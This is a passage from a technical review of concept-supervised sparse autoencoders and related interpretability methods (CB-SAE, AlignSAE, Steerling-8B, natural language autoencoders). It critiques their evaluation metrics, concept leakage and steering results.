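The method limits duplication by adding only concepts that seem to be missing, based on CLIP-Dissect's labels. If CLIP-Dissect mislabels a sofa latent, the CB-SAE may add a second unit for sofas. The remaining latents are frozen, so they can't learn to copy the new units.

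### Where the gains come from

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. They averaged over LLaVA, a variant of LLaVA with a different image encoder, and UnCLIP, which generates images from other images. The steerability average seems too high, because the paper gives a gain of 14% for the LLaVA variant, but the scores in its table work out to 7%. Correcting this lowers the average to about 12%. The steerability gains range from about 27% for LLaVA to 2% for UnCLIP.

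Most of the improvement comes from pruning, as the scores for LLaVA show:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| All latents in the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Remaining latents | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Deleting the lowest-scoring latents raises the average score without improving any latent. The remaining latents alone score about as well as the whole CB-SAE. The new units are easier to interpret than the remaining latents but steer less well. They mainly help by covering concepts the user asked for, which barely affects an average over 32,000 units.

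The interpretability gain also depends on automatic labels. One CLIP model supplied the concept scores for training, and a larger one supplied the labels for testing. The CLIP-Dissect score rose by 50–59%, while a second measure that doesn't use concept names rose by only 8–10%. The researchers repeated the CLIP-Dissect test with several newer image-text models and found similar gains, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. But these models may make the same mistakes, and the evaluation did not use human concept labels. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on CLIP-Dissect naming latents correctly.

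A concept's steerability also depends on the system. For 1,329 concepts with units in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the two steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP encoders, which may partly explain the low correlation.

The loss of fidelity was small. Without further training, CLIP classified 74.07% of ImageNet images correctly using the original SAE's rebuilt activations and 73.78% using the CB-SAE's. This measures functional fidelity, so the squared error might have changed more.

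That result is surprising because the low-scoring latents contribute most to reconstruction. Switching off a latent that scored below average on both measures raised the squared error about four times as much, on average, as switching off one that scored above average on both.

The new units probably make up for some of the roughly 35,500 deleted latents. This makes leakage possible, because the reconstruction loss also trains the concept encoder. A unit named "mansion" can reduce that loss by carrying other information from the deleted latents. Researchers could measure this leakage by testing what else the concept scores predict, as they have done for CBMs.

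### Adding labels after reconstruction

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept all the free latents and added labels in a second stage of training. They taught GPT-2 six facts about each of 1,000 invented people (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city), then froze the model. Their SAE had 10,000 free latents and six *slots*, one for each type of fact.

The SAE first trains without labels. The second stage keeps the usual SAE loss and adds three more:

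- **Label loss.** When a question asks for someone's university, the university slot should be the most active of the six.
- **Decorrelation loss.** This penalises any covariance between a slot and a free latent, so that free latents don't duplicate the slots.
- **Answer loss.** A small network should be able to predict the first token of the answer from the activity of the correct slot.

To test whether the atoms could control GPT-2's answers, the researchers asked it for one fact and added the atom for a different slot to its activation. For example, if they asked when someone was born and added the university atom, GPT-2 was supposed to name that person's university. The paper's results tables give a success rate of 84.7% at layer 6, although its abstract gives 94.8%. Success depended heavily on how strongly the atom was added, dropping to 54% at half the best strength and 23% at five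 times the best strength. In about three quarters of the failures at the best strength, GPT-2 still gave the right kind of answer but the wrong one, such as another university.

Without the decorrelation loss, swaps succeeded only 4.6% of the time, although the slots still identified the type of fact in 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording. The free latents were probably rebuilding that information, so the slots' atoms contributed little to the reconstruction.

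Decorrelation can't remove every kind of duplication. Suppose a slot takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a free latent fires only when the slot is 1. Their covariance is zero, even though the slot's value determines whether the latent fires. The decorrelation loss can also discourage a legitimate free latent, such as one for campuses, because it tends to fire alongside the university slot.

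The answer loss is odd if the slots are supposed to represent only the type of fact. The university slot is a single number, yet the loss rewards it for indicating which university the person attended. In a CBM, this would count as leakage, like the "striped wing" unit that encoded the species in small differences in its value. But without the answer loss, the slots identified the type of fact at close to chance, which is hard to explain because the label loss was still in place.

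Yang and colleagues then tried two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 possible relations. The slots identified the relation correctly at both steps every time. But swaps succeeded only 7.9% of the time, though this was still higher than the 2.7% at most for an ordinary SAE. The researchers suggest that swaps often fail because the answer depends on information at many earlier positions, while their edit changes only one position in one layer.

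A slot can therefore match its label perfectly and still give almost no control. According to the paper, the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from the supervised training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

### Fixing the active concepts in advance

In AlignSAE, the encoder still determines which units are active. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the labels to set which units are active before training begins. Its system reconstructs the vectors that represent text prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on a boat", has a block of ten numbers. The block is zero for prompts without the concept and has the same learned values for every prompt that contains it.

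The system has no L1 penalty, because the labels already fix which blocks are active. It also has no free latents that could duplicate a concept. Because the decoder is linear and a concept's numbers never vary, each concept always adds the same vector v:

rebuilt prompt = sum of vₖ over the concepts in the prompt

This makes the method very similar to the labelled dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built for GPT-2. The paper suggests that longer blocks might separate concepts more finely, but in this version a longer block would still add just one fixed vector per concept.

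Two prompts with the same listed concepts get the same reconstruction, even if their wording differs. Anything missing from the list is either lost or absorbed into the vector for a listed concept that often appears with it. If most boat prompts also mention the sea, the "boat" vector will probably include some information about the sea.

The researchers trained the system on about 1,500 prompts and judged the results mostly by eye. They inspected more than 50 images in which "brown hair" was replaced with "blond hair", and the edit worked in all of them, including those with combinations of concepts that were missing from the training prompts. Some edits also changed other parts of the image. The tested version has no encoder, so it can edit a concept but can't detect one in a new prompt. The researchers describe a version with an encoder but didn't train it.

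### A language model with concepts built in

All of these systems work on a model that has already been trained. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learned its concepts during pretraining. It has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens. Just before the output layer, a *concept module* splits each activation into three parts:

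h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the directions for about 33,000 named concepts, each scaled by its unit's score. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered without labels, and ε is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next token also splits exactly into contributions from k, u and ε.

The split is exact whatever the concepts mean. Since ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h, and the output layer receives the same activation it would have received without the module. With the residual in place, the module therefore isn't a true bottleneck. Pressure to use the concepts comes from training, which randomly drops part of the residual and adds three losses to the usual language-modelling loss:

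- **Concept loss.** The labels apply to short passages, so the model combines the scores of all tokens in a passage: p = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where kₜ is the concept's score at token t. Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give the passage a score of 0.75, which should match the label.
- **Reconstruction loss.** The discovered part u should match what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the concepts in the labels.
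- **Independence loss.** This penalises covariance between the named part and the discovered part.

The last two losses are meant to keep the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones, but they only partly succeeded during pretraining. The covariance rose sharply in the final third, when the model relied more on its own concept predictions and less on the labels. Guide Labs changed the independence loss for the next stage of training so that it also covered the residual.

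The labels were generated automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and software grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages for pretraining. To check the concept names, Guide Labs showed people lists of words typical of a concept. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, and rated the automatic names slightly higher than names written by other people. These results are evidence that the names describe the word lists, but they don't establish that the model's units track those concepts.

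According to Guide Labs, Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in their data and design, so this comparison can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. The company tested this more directly by comparing smaller models with and without the concept module. The module had a small effect on how performance improved with scale, and the effect did not appear to grow. However, the largest of these models used only about 1/250 of Steerling's computing power.

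The named and discovered concepts together accounted for about 88% of the size of the output scores, so the share from named concepts alone may be much lower. Guide Labs also tested a smaller model without the residual, which raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition. Performance fell enough that the company kept the residual, so it evidently carries information that the concepts miss.

Steering was also weaker than the design might suggest. After pretraining, Guide Labs tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on both concept presence and quality. Adding a concept's direction scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. For about a third of the concepts, no steering strength activated the concept's own unit.

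Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of steering during pretraining. It therefore added short phases of training with steering, using two new losses. When training adds a concept's direction, the first loss rewards the concept's unit for activating, and the second rewards the model for choosing words typical of that concept.

### Do the names describe causes?

Training a model to pass interpretability tests makes those tests less informative. After steering training, adding the "finance" direction should make Steerling write words such as "investors" and "markets", because the loss rewarded that. But this doesn't show that the finance unit controls what the model writes about markets without steering. The unit might respond to a formal tone that is common in financial text, or carry other information alongside finance.

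Guide Labs acknowledges that leakage can make a unit's name incomplete even when the unit's exact contribution to an output is known. Steerling has an advantage in measuring that contribution because its concept directions are part of the calculation that produces the output. AlignSAE and the CB-SAE added their concept units after GPT-2 and CLIP were frozen, so those units may describe the activations in a way the model never used.

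A text version of the edited-image test that Klotz and colleagues used would give better evidence about the names. Researchers could change a passage's topic while keeping its tone and most of its wording. People would need to check the edits, since the automatic labeller may make the same mistakes as the model trained on its labels.

A second useful test would be to train the same model with concept labels shuffled between passages. If its benchmark scores and concept contribution hardly changed, those measures would be weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Such a result seems possible for Steerling, because the discovered concepts and the residual could carry the information missing from the shuffled units. De Santis and colleagues found a similar problem in CBMs, where nonsense phrases sometimes worked nearly as well as real concepts.

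To show that named concepts cause a model's behavior, researchers need to test interventions that weren't part of its training. For example, they could change a named concept in the middle of a reasoning problem and compare the result with what the model does when the input contains the new concept. They could also remove the discovered concepts and the residual to see how much the named concepts can do alone. AlignSAE ran a test of this kind with two-step questions, and its slots mostly failed even though they matched the labels perfectly.

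### Reconstructing activations through text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, replace the dictionary with text. The encoder turns an activation into a written passage, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the activation from that passage. Nobody has to supply a list of concepts or name thousands of latents afterwards. The text can also express relationships between concepts, such as who did what to whom, which a list of active latents leaves out.

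Readable text can still be a wrong explanation, because reconstruction rewards text that helps the decoder. Suppose an activation represents a question about the capital of France. The passage "a tourist asks for directions to the Eiffel Tower" might help the decoder rebuild the activation quite well because it points to France and Paris, even though the question doesn't involve a tourist. If the decoder has learned to ignore such details, inventing one doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

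The words could also work as a code. An encoder and decoder that train together could learn to use "large" and "big" for different things, even though a human reader would treat them as synonyms. This form of leakage could be harder to notice than a suspicious score in a CBM because the passage would look like an ordinary explanation.

A squared-error loss also penalizes false statements about small features only lightly. In the earlier example, the nuisance feature has length 3 and the label feature has length 1. Wrongly marking the nuisance feature as present adds a squared error of 9 if the decoder includes it in the reconstruction. The same mistake about the label feature adds only 1, although that feature determines the answer.

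Paraphrasing the passage before decoding would help expose a code, since rewording should preserve the meaning, but it wouldn't catch the imaginary tourist. For that, researchers would have to check individual claims against the input, or change one claim at a time and see whether the rebuilt activation changes the model's behaviour as the new text implies.
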